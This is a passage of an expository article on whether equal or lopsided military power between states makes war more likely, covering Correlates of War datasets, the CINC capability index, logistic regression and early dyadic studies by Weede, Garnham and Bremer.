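# Power parity and preponderance as predictors of war between states

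## The question, the two predictions and the data

For more than half a century, political scientists have tested whether two states are more likely to go to war when they are about equally strong or when one is far stronger than the other. They call the first condition parity and the second preponderance, which many of them define as an advantage of at least ten to one. They use lists of the wars fought since 1816 to compare the pairs of states that fought each other to the far larger number that did not.

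In the summer of 1870, France and Prussia were both major powers, and neither could count on an easy victory. France declared war on 19 July and had lost by the following February. *Steps to War Assignment and Instructions*, a teaching text with a table of past confrontations, puts the deaths at about 200,000. Perhaps the war came because the two were so close in strength that each government could believe it would win. Or perhaps their closeness had kept the peace until then, and Prussia would have attacked years earlier if it had been much stronger than France. This case fits both explanations, and a single war between unequal states cannot decide between them either. For example, the same table includes the war in which Italy, by far the stronger state, imposed its terms on Ethiopia in May 1936.

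### Two predictions

Balance-of-power theorists, most famously Hans Morgenthau and Kenneth Waltz, expect parity to keep the peace. They argue that without a world government, only the strength of other states can restrain a strong state. A government that wants more territory is deterred from attacking an equal because it would suffer heavy losses and might well be defeated. Attacking a much weaker neighbour carries neither risk, so sooner or later a stronger state will do it.

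This argument is partly about alliances, since several states can combine against one that grows too strong, but its supporters also apply it to two states alone. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, cites Quincy Wright, who expected great instability in a world of two states unless they were very nearly equal in power or had frontiers that were far apart or hard to cross. Arnold Wolfers thought a balance of power was safer in the long run than dominance, even by states that seem peace-loving.

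A. F. K. Organski and Geoffrey Blainey expected the opposite, that parity makes war more likely. Organski wrote that "the greatly stronger side need not fight at all to get what it wants", and that the weaker side would be foolish to fight. Blainey argued that wars begin when two governments disagree about which of them is stronger. They can hardly disagree when one has ten times the resources of the other, but at parity each side has reason to hope it would win. Organski also held that the danger comes when a rising state catches up with a dominant one, an idea that grew into power transition theory.

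Powell shows why logic alone does not decide between the two predictions. Suppose one state demands a strip of territory from another. If the demand stays fixed, a weaker target is more likely to give way, so war becomes less likely as the gap in power widens. But a government that knows its neighbour has grown weaker will ask for more, perhaps the whole province, and the neighbour may fight for the province even though it would have given up the strip. Organski's side of the debate stresses the target's readiness to concede, and the balance-of-power side stresses the growth of the demand. The two sides disagree about which effect is larger and under what conditions.

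If the stronger side gets what it wants without fighting, as Organski argues, then a pair counts as peaceful even when the weaker state hands over a province. A finding that lopsided pairs fight less would therefore show only that they have fewer recorded wars, and the weaker state may still lose a great deal.

### From the whole system to pairs of states

Early statistical work studied the system as a whole rather than pairs of states. In 1972 J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey examined how capability was distributed among the major powers from 1820 to 1965, and asked whether the system saw more war when that distribution was even or when it was concentrated. As Powell summarises it, an even distribution was more stable in the nineteenth century and less stable in the twentieth. Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* later suggested that such studies had confused the concentration of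 power in two states with the clustering of alliances into two blocs. Wars were smaller when power was concentrated in two states, but war was more likely to break out when alliances clustered into two blocs.

Researchers turned to pairs of states partly because a relationship that changes sign between centuries is hard to use as a basis for further research. There is also only one international system to observe, and a figure for the whole system cannot show whether the states that fought were evenly matched. Geller and Singer (1998), in *War-prone dyads*, add that theory about pairs was more fully worked out than theory about single states.

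Researchers were slow to agree. Among the studies that Powell reviewed in 1996, Siverson and Tennefoss found parity more peaceful, Kim and Moul, in separate work, found preponderance more peaceful, and work by Maoz and by Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman showed no significant relation. Mansfield found war least likely at both extremes. These researchers studied different periods and sets of states, and some of their disagreement comes from seemingly minor technical choices about data.

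### What counts as a state, a war and a dispute

Most of the tests use lists from the Correlates of War Project (COW), which Singer and the historian Melvin Small began. Researchers arrange them by dyad-year, which is one pair of states (a dyad) in one year. France and Prussia, for example, have a dyad-year without a war in 1869 and one with a war in 1870. With 195 states there are 195 × 194 / 2 = 18,915 pairs, so ten years produce almost 190,000 dyad-years. Researchers then add a measure of the two states' relative strength to each dyad-year, usually from COW's CINC score, which is a state's average share of six world totals such as population and military spending.

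The list includes only countries that meet the rules in the Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership List Codebook* (2024). Before 1920, a state needed more than 500,000 people and diplomatic missions, at the rank of chargé d'affaires or above, with both Britain and France. After 1920, it needed either membership of the League of Nations or the United Nations, or 500,000 people and missions from two major powers. Small and Singer chose Britain and France because other governments mostly followed their lead on recognition. They also made exceptions by judgement. For example, Slovakia is absent for the Second World War, although more than 25 states recognised it, because it had signed control of its foreign policy over to Germany.

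Griffiths and Butcher (2013), in *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816-2011*, object that the rules exclude many mid-sized states before 1920. This is a problem for the present question because an Asian or African kingdom that never received a French envoy cannot appear in the data as the weaker state in an unequal pair.

COW defines war as sustained combat between organised armed forces that causes at least 1,000 battle-related deaths within twelve months (Sarkees, *The COW Typology of War*). An interstate war must have members of the state system on both sides. The count covers only soldiers, including those who die of wounds, or of disease in the war theatre. The threshold applies to all participants' deaths combined, so a war in which one side suffers nearly all of them still qualifies. A state counts as a participant if it loses 100 soldiers or sends 1,000 into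 active combat. Sarkees (2023), in *Inter-state Wars (Version 4.0)*, adds that both sides must be capable of "effective resistance", which distinguishes wars from massacres and excludes unresisted invasions.

COW assigns a war to a category by who does most of the fighting, and a war can change category partway through. It dates the interstate war between Iraq and the coalition led by the United States from 19 March to 2 May 2003, and puts the years of fighting that followed on a separate list of wars between states and non-state forces. The interstate list stops in 2007, so it omits Russia's war against Ukraine, which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) includes among the current conflicts between states.

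The death figures are less precise than a threshold of exactly 1,000 suggests. Sarkees notes that one source may give two or three times as many deaths as another for the same war, and that governments have reasons to distort the numbers. Where historians report only total casualties, COW assumes one death for every three wounded. Whether a short border war passes the threshold may depend on which estimate is used, though a large war passes under any of them.

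Wars are rare, so many researchers study militarized disputes instead. The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* covers cases from 1816 to 2014 in which one state explicitly threatened, displayed or used military force against another, including naval shows of force. Between 1993 and 2001 there were about 300 disputes but only a handful of interstate wars.

Disputes outnumber wars, but the data on them contain more errors. *Rationale for Militarized Interstate Confrontations (MIC) Dataset* (2023) describes thousands of errors in the COW disputes from before 2002 and offers a replacement dataset. MIC is a competitor to COW, but COW's own checks also suggest a problem. For one update in 2007, the project looked into reports about nearly 150 disputes and changed 74. A more basic problem is that most disputes never come near war, so evidence that lopsided pairs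 of states have fewer disputes is at best indirect evidence about wars.

### Which pairs belong in the comparison

Paraguay and Laos have never fought, for reasons unrelated to their relative strength. Many pairs of states have no chance of conflict, which Bennett (2006), in *Exploring Operationalizations of Political Relevance*, describes as the main argument against using every pair in the world. Researchers usually keep only "politically relevant" pairs instead. Lemke and Reed (2001), in *The Relevance of Politically Relevant Dyads*, define these as pairs of neighbours plus pairs with at least one major power, and ask whether this non-random selection distorts the conclusions.

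The rule misses some cases. Lemke (1995) gives the example of Israel and Iraq, which share no border and are not major powers, although Iraqi troops fought in the Arab-Israeli war of 1948. The rule may also make parity look more dangerous than it does in the full set of pairs. It keeps every pairing of a major power with a small distant country, nearly all of which are lopsided and peaceful, but drops the pairings of small distant countries with each other, many of which are evenly matched and just as peaceful. The war rate for "even pairs" therefore depends on which pairs a study starts with.

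### How to read a regression result

Most of the later tests use logistic regression, a method for outcomes that either happen or do not. The researcher estimates an equation of the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where p is the probability of a war (or a dispute) in a given dyad-year, and the x's are features of the pair such as its capability ratio or whether the two are neighbours. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds. If x₁ rises by one unit and everything else stays the same, the odds are multiplied by e to the power b₁. A positive coefficient thus means higher odds, a negative one lower odds, and zero no change.

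*The Balance of Power and War*, a textbook chapter with computer code, works through an example using militarized confrontations from 1816 to 2014, most of them well short of war. The data are directed, so every pair of states appears twice a year, once with each state as the possible initiator. The coefficient on the logarithm of the capability ratio is 0.084, after allowing for distance, shared borders, major-power status and the time since the pair's last confrontation. Moving from equality to a ten-to-one advantage raises the logarithm by 2.3, which multiplies a state's odds of starting a confrontation by about 1.21. A chance of 1 in 1,000 a year would become roughly 1.2 in 1,000. Sharing a border has a coefficient of 3.14, which multiplies the odds by 23.

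The chapter takes this result as evidence that stronger states start more fights, and so as support for balance-of-power theory. When it repeats the analysis with each pair listed once, the sign reverses and lopsided pairs become less likely to have a confrontation, which appears to support the other school. The chapter presents this reversal as an unsolved puzzle and a warning about how easily results change.

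The two analyses need not contradict each other, because they address different questions. In 1,000 dyad-years of parity, for example, each side might start five confrontations, for a total of ten. In 1,000 dyad-years of preponderance, the strong side might start five and the weak side one, for a total of six. Strong states would then start five times as many confrontations as their weak partners, even though the unequal pairs had fewer confrontations overall. The two schools make opposing predictions about whether a pair fights. Evidence on which side starts the fight bears on their reasoning but cannot settle which prediction is right.

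Which side wins a war is a separate question from whether war occurs and who initiates it. France, for example, initiated the war of 1870 and lost. The Correlates of War (COW) project records the initiator as the side that made the first attack in strength, regardless of who provoked whom, and bases the winner on the consensus of historians. Evidence that stronger states usually win their wars does not show how often they fight them.

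All such estimates are limited by the small number of wars. COW lists 95 interstate wars between 1816 and 2007. If a researcher sorts the dyad-years into several bands of relative strength and one band contains five wars, chance alone could easily have made it two or nine. The hundreds of thousands of peaceful dyad-years add little, because most of the information about what precedes a war comes from the wars themselves. Recoding two or three cases can therefore change a coefficient noticeably. *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007* found that more than 30 percent of the 95 needed corrections to whether they counted as wars, who took part, who started them or how they ended. Beck, King and Zeng complained that findings about international conflict are usually statistically weak and vary with small changes in the model, the index or the choice of cases.

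Multi-state wars raise the number of warring pairs, but by less than they seem to. The dyadic list in the Correlates of War Project's *COW War Data, 1816* breaks each large war into pairs, and includes a pair only if each state lost at least 100 soldiers in battles with the other or sent at least 1,000 troops into them. The Second World War becomes a long series of entries, but many of them result from the same few decisions in Berlin and Tokyo, so they are not independent. Hoff and Ward (2004) point out in *Modeling Dependencies in International Relations Networks* that most studies nevertheless treat the relationships between states as independent of one another. The margins of error published in those studies are probably too narrow.

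## How a state's capability is measured

Both predictions concern relative power, which nobody can observe directly. The political scientist Robert Dahl defined power in 1957 as the ability of A to get B to do what B would not otherwise do. Measuring that requires knowing what B would have done without A's influence, which is almost always impossible for two countries. Morgenthau instead listed nine components of national power: geography, resources, industrial capacity, military preparedness, population, national character, morale, and the quality of diplomacy and of government. *The Balance of Power and War* explains that most conflict researchers follow Morgenthau's approach but keep only the components they can count. They measure what a state has and assume that this roughly matches what the state could do to another.

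### The CINC score

The usual measure of a state's capability is the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey assembled the first version of the data for their study of the major powers. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* now covers every member of the state system from 1816 to 2022. It gives six figures for each state and year: two for armed forces (military spending and military personnel), two for industry (iron and steel production and energy consumption) and two for population (total and urban).

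To turn these into one score, COW adds up each component over all states, divides each state's figure by that world total, and averages the six shares. *Kantian fractionalization predicts the conflict propensity of the international system* (2014) writes the formula as

CINC = (TPR + UPR + ISPR + ECR + MER + MPR) / 6

where the terms are the state's shares of total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military expenditure and military personnel. A score of 0.05 means that the state has, on average, 5 percent of the world's total of each component.

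Suppose that Arland is a large, poor country with an enormous army, and Bessia is a small, rich one. Both are invented.

| Component | World total | Arland | Share | Bessia | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military spending | $1,000 billion | $20 billion | 0.020 | $30 billion | 0.030 |
| Military personnel | 20 million | 1.2 million | 0.060 | 100,000 | 0.005 |
| Iron and steel (tons) | 1,000 million | 20 million | 0.020 | 8 million | 0.008 |
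| Energy (tons of coal equivalent) | 10,000 million | 200 million | 0.020 | 80 million | 0.008 |
| Total population | 5,000 million | 500 million | 0.100 | 20 million | 0.004 |
| Urban population | 2,000 million | 160 million | 0.080 | 10 million | 0.005 |
| **CINC (average share)** | | | **0.050** | | **0.010** |

Arland's score is five times Bessia's, and four-fifths of it comes from the number of civilians and soldiers Arland has. Bessia spends 50% more on its armed forces, and about eighteen times as much per soldier, but military spending is only one of six components. COW weights the components equally by convention and did not derive the weights from evidence about which resources win wars.

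Dividing by world totals removes the units, which makes it possible to average soldiers with tons of steel. It also means that the ratio between two states can change when neither state does. If a populous farming country joins the state system and raises the world's recorded population by a quarter, while adding almost nothing to the other five totals, Arland's population share falls from 0.100 to 0.080 and Bessia's from 0.004 to 0.0032. The ratio of their CINC scores drops from 5.0 to about 4.7, because population now contributes less to both scores and Arland's score depends on it more than Bessia's does.

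Something like this happened in 1860, when China entered the COW system with a score of 0.174. Gibler (2017), in the appendix *Lack of change in CINC scores across time*, reports an average effect of 0.005 on the other members' scores and regards it as small. It is small in absolute terms, but the average score among the 46 members that year was only about 0.022. No other year's entrants changed the average by more than 0.001, so the problem mostly affects comparisons of scores from before 1860 with later ones.

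### Ratio, logarithm and share

Researchers then combine the two states' scores into one number for the pair. The capability ratio is the stronger state's score divided by the weaker's, which for Arland and Bessia is 0.050 / 0.010 = 5. Some studies take its natural logarithm, 1.61. Others use the stronger state's share of the pair's combined capability, 0.050 / 0.060 = 0.833, or divide the weaker state's score by the stronger's, which gives 0.2. Any of these four measures can be converted into the others, but the same difference between two pairs of states can be large on one scale and small on another.

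| Capability ratio | Logarithm of the ratio | Stronger side's share | Weaker divided by stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 0.833 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.909 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.990 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

The spacing matters because a logistic regression assigns the same change in the log odds to every unit of a variable. A researcher who uses the stronger side's share therefore assumes that the step from equality to two to one (0.167) matters about twice as much as the step from ten to one to a hundred to one (0.081). All ratios beyond a hundred to one fall in the last hundredth of the scale. With the raw ratio, the step from ten to a hundred counts ninety times as much as the step from one to two. With the logarithm, every tenfold increase counts the same.

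The share is a sensible choice if a government already considers war hopeless when its opponent is ten times as strong, because further increases in the opponent's advantage should then make little difference. But if a state with a thousandfold advantage can do things that a state with a tenfold advantage cannot, the share will hide the difference almost completely.

With the raw ratio, a few extremely unequal pairs can also determine the slope of a regression line. In a world of six billion, a country of 10,000 people with no army, industry or large town contributes only a population share of about 0.0000017, so its CINC score is about 0.0000003. Against a state with a score of 0.14, the capability ratio is roughly 500,000. On the raw scale, this pair is more than 50,000 times as far from parity as a pair at ten to one.

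Gibler repeated an analysis of militarized disputes, covering about 650,000 dyad-years, with different forms of the measure. When Gibler divided the weaker score by the stronger, the more equal pairs had somewhat more disputes, but the estimate just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. With the raw capability ratio, the relation was significant in most versions of the analysis. The appendix describes this as preponderance being associated with conflict, but the significant coefficients in its table are negative, meaning the more lopsided pairs had fewer disputes. In either case, the relation disappeared once Gibler accounted for small island states, which are the weaker side in many of the most extreme ratios and rarely have disputes.

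None of these forms accounts for the distance between the two states. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) criticises this omission because a state's strength declines with distance from home.

### Missing and doubtful figures

The measure depends on accurate figures for all six components. In Gibler's count of 14,129 state-years between 1816 and 2001, military spending is missing in 14 percent, far more often than any other component. Iron and steel production is zero in 56 percent of the state-years, and urban population is zero in 21 percent. Only 39 percent have neither a missing value nor a zero.

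Most countries made no steel for most of this period, so a zero can be correct, and Gibler thinks that much of the coding is. But a component that is zero for both states in a pair cannot help to distinguish them. A comparison of two small agrarian states may therefore depend on population, energy and whatever COW could find out about their armies. The comparison is least informative for such pairs, which make up much of the world outside the major powers.

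Missing values distort the scores more. COW calculates a score unless four or more components are missing, and nearly a fifth of state-years have a score despite at least one gap. If Bessia kept its military budget secret and its score were the average of the other five shares, the score would fall from 0.010 to 0.006, and Arland would appear more than eight times as strong as Bessia instead of five times as strong. Governments have reasons to conceal military spending, and records disappear during wars, so the gaps probably cluster around the years that matter most for predicting war.

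Many of the recorded values are estimates. Gibler used COW's quality codes to calculate the share of figures that came directly from an identifiable source, which was 95 percent for energy, 87 percent for total population, 44 percent for iron and steel, and 21 percent for urban population. COW extrapolated most of the remaining urban figures from other years or estimated them by regression. It provides no quality codes for military spending or personnel.

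According to the notes on military personnel that Our World in Data reproduces, COW's researchers wanted the size of each army on 1 January but often could not find a figure for that date. Where sources conflicted, they chose the number that best matched the contemporary data and seemed historically plausible. They filled gaps with estimates only in periods without a war or similar upheaval, because armies change size too quickly during such upheavals.

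A single data-entry error can distort a state's CINC score. Correlates of War found that it had recorded Russia's military personnel in 2000 as 15.2 million instead of 1.004 million. Correcting this one value out of about 72,000 lowered Russia's CINC score from 0.11 to 0.05. Until then, every capability ratio involving Russia in that year had been wrong by a factor of about two. A later revision corrected the figures for Singapore, whose recorded urban population had sometimes exceeded its total population.

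Errors of this size are probably uncommon. When COW rebuilt the energy series and rechecked several of the others for version 3.0, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.99. The project still warns that the quality of the data varies greatly between states and years, and that each component has peculiarities that make comparisons over long periods risky.

### Whether the ratio predicts who prevails

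Even if its figures were perfect, CINC might not measure power. One check is whether states with higher scores tend to get their way in disputes. If CINC captured fighting strength, a state with ten times its opponent's score should win far more often than one whose score equals its opponent's.

Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, carried out this test on militarized disputes and found the capability ratio "barely better than random guessing". Guessing has a particular meaning in such tests. Most disputes end without a clear winner. Someone who knew nothing about the two states could forecast a stalemate with the same high probability every time, and would do fairly well. A measure of power is useful only to the extent that it produces smaller forecasting errors than this uninformed guess:

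error reduction = 1 − (error using the measure / error of the uninformed guess)

The result is zero if the measure adds nothing and one if its forecasts are perfect. Carroll and Kenkel report that the capability ratio scores close to zero.

Kenkel and Carroll then built a replacement, the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score, from the same underlying data. It estimates how a dispute between two given states would end, including the probability that each side would win. Their *Replication Data for: Prediction, Proxies, and Power* outlines the procedure. They first filled in the missing values several times with different plausible numbers, so that the results would reflect the uncertainty about the gaps. On each completed dataset, they trained a set of machine-learning models to predict the outcomes of past disputes from the two sides' capability components. They then combined the models'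 predictions and applied the combined model to pairs of states in other studies, including pairs that had no dispute.

The main difference from CINC is that these models estimate the weights of the six components from past disputes instead of fixing them in advance. They can give steel less weight than military spending, or count a large army as an advantage only when the state has the money to support it. A model this flexible may fit the disputes it was trained on but predict new ones poorly, so researchers usually test it by cross-validation. They divide the disputes into groups, train the model on all but one, test it on the group left out, and repeat this until they have tested it on every group.

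Carroll and Kenkel report that DOE is "an order of magnitude better" than the capability ratio at predicting dispute outcomes. Both measures use the same data, so much of the capability ratio's failure must come from its formula. But ten times a very small reduction in error can still leave most of the error in place, and the six components may not contain the information needed to predict the rest.

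The test may also underrate CINC, because weak states do not get into disputes with strong ones at random. Those that do may have unusually good terrain, a powerful friend, or a cause that matters more to them than to their opponent. Capability will therefore look less decisive in actual disputes than it would if states were paired at random. Most disputes also stay far short of war and may end without either side testing its strength, so a ratio that fails to predict the outcome of a fishing dispute could still help predict the outcome of a full-scale war.

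The same selection affects DOE. Knox, Lucas and Cho (2022) warn in *Testing Causal Theories with Learned Proxies* that a machine-learned measure can miss part of the concept, contain random noise, or pick up something else. If rich states start only the disputes they are likely to win, a model trained on those disputes would count their caution as strength, and a researcher who used its scores to explain when disputes begin would be mixing the two. Knox and colleagues argue that in many common settings researchers can still test whether an effect exists and which direction it runs, though they usually cannot estimate its size accurately.

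*Modeling “Effectiveness” in International Relations* takes the idea of learning from outcomes further. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a method for rating competitors from the results of their contests, much as one might rate chess players. In its basic form, the probability that state i beats state j is

aᵢ / (aᵢ + aⱼ)

where the a's are the states' unobserved abilities, which the researcher estimates from who beat whom. The stronger side's share has the same form, with CINC scores in place of the abilities. If CINC measured ability in this sense, a ten-to-one advantage would mean a 91 percent chance of winning. Carroll and Kenkel's result is evidence against reading the share this way.

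### GDP, surplus and weapons

Other researchers have replaced the components instead of the formula. Before CINC existed, some used gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, reasoning that a larger economy can build larger forces. GDP is less tied to a particular era than steel is, but it includes the food a poor population needs to survive, which a government cannot divert to military use.

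In 2020, Anders, Fariss and Markowitz proposed surplus domestic product, which is GDP minus the amount needed to keep the whole population at bare subsistence. They count only this surplus as available for "guns or butter". Michael Beckley had suggested a different adjustment in 2018, multiplying GDP by GDP per head. He argued that populous countries spend heavily on feeding, policing and administering their people, and that GDP per head roughly indicates how efficiently a country uses its resources.

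These adjustments can reverse a comparison. Suppose income per head is $2,000 a year in Arland and $40,000 in Bessia, and subsistence costs $1,000 a year.

| Measure | Arland | Bessia | Stronger state |
|---|---|---|---|
| CINC | 0.050 | 0.010 | Arland, 5 to 1 |
| GDP | $1,000 billion | $800 billion | Arland, 1.25 to 1 |
| Surplus domestic product | $500 billion | $780 billion | Bessia, 1.6 to 1 |
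| GDP × GDP per head (Arland = 1) | 1 | 16 | Bessia, 16 to 1 |

A study using GDP would count this pair as close to parity, while one using Beckley's measure would count it as preponderance, with Bessia the stronger state. If the two countries went to war, the war would support one school in the first study and the other in the second.

Part of the difference is arithmetic. Beckley's measure multiplies GDP by GDP per head, which is the same as squaring GDP and dividing by population. If two countries have equal populations, one needs only 3.2 times the other's GDP to reach a ratio of ten to one. A researcher who switches from CINC to Beckley's measure therefore has to choose a new threshold for preponderance to replace the customary ten to one.

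Military equipment is a more direct measure. Mark Souva and J Andrés Gannon have each published datasets built on countries' equipment, such as combat aircraft, warships and armoured vehicles. These come closer to measuring what a state could use next month, whereas GDP indicates what it might build over several years. However, a government that expects a war buys weapons, and its rival does the same, so two states may be evenly armed because they are already hostile. The same problem affects the third of CINC that consists of military spending and personnel. It affects population much less, although population is a poorer guide to military strength.

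### China and the United States

The best-known problem with CINC is that it has ranked China first, ahead of the United States, since the 1990s. In version 4.0 of the data, China's score for 2007 is about 0.20 and that of the United States is about 0.14. This makes China 1.4 times as strong, even though the United States had eleven aircraft carriers that year and China had none.

In 2007 China made more than a third of the world's steel and had about a fifth of its people, and these two shares alone added about 0.09 to its score. The United States accounted for over 40 percent of the world's military spending, but this added only about 0.07 to its score because the index averages six shares. By contrast, Beckley's measure, which multiplies GDP by GDP per head, favoured the United States by roughly seventy to one. At market exchange rates, American GDP was about four times China's and GDP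 per head about eighteen times. Adjusting for China's lower prices would shrink the ratio considerably, so researchers also have to choose whether to adjust.

A seventy-to-one advantage is also hard to believe. Neither figure is a good estimate of how a war between the two states would have gone, since the outcome would have depended on where they fought and over what. But the example shows that CINC gives great weight to sheer size, as it did in the nineteenth century. China entered the data in 1860 with more than a sixth of the world's recorded capability, yet a British and French force of under 20,000 men occupied Beijing that October.

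CINC systematically overstates the strength of poor, populous states, which biases tests of parity. It will record some pairs as evenly matched when the richer state was much stronger, and others as lopsided when the two were close. Adding cases would average out purely random error, but it will not correct this bias.

### What the indices leave out

In 1940 Germany defeated France in six weeks, although the two sides had forces of similar size in the west. The two sides differed largely in how they organised and used their forces. None of the indices includes a component for skill or organisation. Beckley's index comes closest, on the assumption that countries with productive economies also tend to have competent armies.

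CINC also omits software, so two air forces with the same aircraft count as equal even if one has far better systems for finding targets and sharing information between pilots. Military spending includes some of what a government pays for such systems, but the measure counts a dollar spent on software the same as a dollar spent on boots. CINC has no component for nuclear weapons either, so acquiring them raises a country's score only through what it spends.

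Resolve is harder still to measure, because it depends on the issue. The United States had far more resources than North Vietnam but used only part of them, while North Vietnam committed nearly everything it had. *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* models power as depending on effort as well as raw capabilities. Coalition partners may each hold back, hoping the others will do the fighting, so a coalition's power is not the sum of its members'. The model's estimates, based on how disputes escalated and ended, include a "force multiplier" for each country, which is how much fighting power it gets from a given effort. Most tests of parity use only the two states' own scores and do not account for effort or help from others.

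### How much the choice matters

*The Balance of Power and War* compares many of these measures and concludes that they all correlate strongly, so the choice among them is unlikely to make a massive difference. This is plausible because every measure puts the United States far above Nauru, and most pairs of states are so unequal that no reasonable measure would reverse their ranking. If the aim is only to separate roughly equal pairs from extremely lopsided ones, CINC will usually classify a pair correctly.

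Two measures can correlate highly across all states and still disagree widely about particular pairs. If states typically differ from the average by a factor of ten, and a new measure typically differs from the old one by a factor of two, the logarithms of the two measures would correlate at about 0.96. But if the disagreements are independent, two states that are exactly equal on the old measure would typically be about 2.7 to 1 apart on the new one, which gives the stronger side a share of 0.73. The correlation is high because countries vary so much in size, and it shows little about whether the measures agree on pairs near parity, on which much of the debate depends.

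Carroll and Kenkel provide direct evidence that the choice of measure can matter. They repeated 18 earlier analyses that used relative power as a control variable, replacing the standard measure with DOE. The statistical fit usually improved, including for cases left out when fitting the models. This is evidence that DOE is a better control variable, but it does not show that the earlier conclusions were wrong. However, in a separate replication of a study on how the division of benefits affects conflict, using DOE overturned the original finding.

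*The Balance of Power and War* also finds that relative capability barely changes the predicted chance of a confrontation, whichever side of the debate the coefficient supports. A better measure could still be worthwhile, because random errors in a measure tend to pull its estimated effect towards zero. A small coefficient on the CINC ratio could therefore mean either that the balance of power hardly matters or that CINC measures it badly.

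## How often evenly matched and lopsided pairs go to war

Most researchers who have compared pairs of states by relative strength have found more war near parity, even with these imperfect measures. They agree less about how large an advantage a state needs before the risk falls. Most wars since 1816 were between unequal sides, which seems at first to contradict the finding about parity.

### Neighbours in the Cold War

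In 1976 the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published two early tests. Both covered only neighbouring states, which excluded most of the pairs that could never have fought.

Weede (1976), in *Overwhelming Preponderance as a Pacifying Condition Among Contiguous Asian Dyads, 1950–1969*, claimed that only an advantage of about ten to one substantially reduces the risk of war, whereas the usual hypothesis is that the risk falls steadily as the gap in power widens. Weede's claim is plausible, because a government facing an enemy three times as strong may still hope to hold out until help arrives or the enemy tires, but it has much less reason for such hopes when the enemy is ten times as strong.

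Weede chose Asia because, he argued, neighbours there had more irreconcilable conflicts of interest in the 1950s and 1960s than neighbours elsewhere, and lacked the multilateral arrangements that neutralised conflicts in other regions. Relative strength can affect whether two states fight only if they have something to fight about, so Asia was a sensible place to look. But the result may not apply to neighbours who are on good terms.

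The data mostly supported the hypothesis, but the result was statistically significant only in combination with other explanatory variables. The simple difference between pairs above and below ten to one could therefore have been due to chance. This is not surprising for such a short period, since the list of wars in *Lack of change in CINC scores across time*, Gibler's appendix on capability scores, has only seven that began in East, South or Southeast Asia in those twenty years. Weede's theory called for the extra variables, so the result is more credible than if they had been added after the simple comparison was not significant.

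In *Power Parity and Lethal International Violence, 1969–1973*, Garnham (1976) studied neighbouring states over only five years and counted violence that killed people, whether or not it grew into a war. The 1969 border fighting between China and the Soviet Union would count, although it is not on the list of interstate wars. Garnham expected such violence to be more likely between equally powerful states, and the data supported this.

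Garnham also built a discriminant function, which is a formula for sorting cases into two groups. It has the general form

D = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

where each x describes the pair on one indicator. Garnham used area, gross national product, military manpower and defence spending. The method picks the weights (the w's) that best separate the violent pairs from the peaceful ones, and it then predicts violence for any pair whose D falls on the violent side of a cut-off. Garnham thought the function might be useful for prediction. However, weights that fit one five-year period well can do much worse in the next, especially when there are few violent pairs to learn from.

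Both studies found that evenly matched pairs go to war more often than lopsided ones, but they support slightly different claims. If Weede is right about the threshold, a pair at five to one is nearly as likely to fight as a pair at parity. Garnham's hypothesis concerns equality itself, so it suggests that the five-to-one pair should already be less likely to fight. Neither study included enough wars to distinguish between these two patterns.

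### All pairs of states, 1816 to 1965

*Dangerous Dyads* (Bremer 1992) used a much larger sample: every pair of states in the system over 150 years. It examined seven features that earlier writers had linked to war, namely geographic closeness, near-equal power, major-power status, alliance, lack of democracy, economic development and militarization. Individually, these features were generally related to the outbreak of war in the expected way.

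Bremer then put them into one model. In order of declining importance, the features of a war-prone pair were:

1. The two states are neighbours.
2. They are not allied.
3. They do not have advanced economies.
4. They are not democracies.
5. Neither has an overwhelming preponderance of power.
6. At least one is a major power.

Preponderance thus lowered the risk of war in Bremer's data, but four other features mattered more. Ray (2005), in *Constructing Multivariate Analyses (of Dangerous Dyads)*, notes that the difference in power came last of the seven when Bremer examined the features separately. The separate and combined rankings use different measures, so they don't show that its effect grew when Bremer added the controls. Bremer based the separate ranking on Z-scores, which measure the strength of the evidence against a chance result, while Ray ranked the features in the combined models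 by the proportional change each made in the probability of war. A feature can have a large estimated effect but a low Z-score if few wars bear on it.

Ray also found a contradiction in Bremer's article. In one passage, Bremer writes that overwhelming preponderance makes war more likely, but his tables and conclusion indicate that it makes war less likely. Ray decided, after some hesitation, that Bremer meant less likely.

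The exact rank deserves little weight. In a 1993 follow-up article, Bremer added a variable for whether the world had a dominant power at the time. Democracy then became by far the most important factor in the model of war, and alliances, which had ranked second, no longer had a statistically significant effect.

The general pattern seems more robust than the ranking. Buhaug (2005), in *Dangerous Dyads Revisited*, repeated Bremer's analysis with updated data and several other statistical models. This was partly because a pair at peace this year will very probably be at peace next year, so successive dyad-years are not independent evidence, and Bremer's model has since become less popular. The other models gave fairly similar results. The finding about democracy changed most, and it depended on how Buhaug measured democracy.

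Later studies often included relative power as a control variable while testing something else, usually whether democracies fight each other. Ray tabulated twelve studies of conflict published between 1993 and 2002, and eleven of them included the capability ratio. In eight, more unequal pairs had less conflict; in two, there was no significant relation; and in one, more unequal pairs had more conflict. This count overstates the evidence because Ray chose the studies partly by personal preference, they drew on much the same data, and Bruce Russett or John Oneal wrote or co-wrote six of the twelve. Most also examined militarized disputes, and Bremer's 1993 results suggest that some features affect disputes and wars differently.

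*Toward A General Understanding of Parity and War* reported that many independent studies of pairs of states suggest a link between parity and war, although studies of the whole international system had found nothing consistent. Thirty years later, *Power, Parity, and Place* reported that the field still had no consensus on whether parity or preponderance is more likely to trigger militarized disputes.

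### After a dispute has begun

Bremer's comparison includes many pairs of states with nothing to fight over. One way to exclude them is to look only at disputes and ask which ones become wars.

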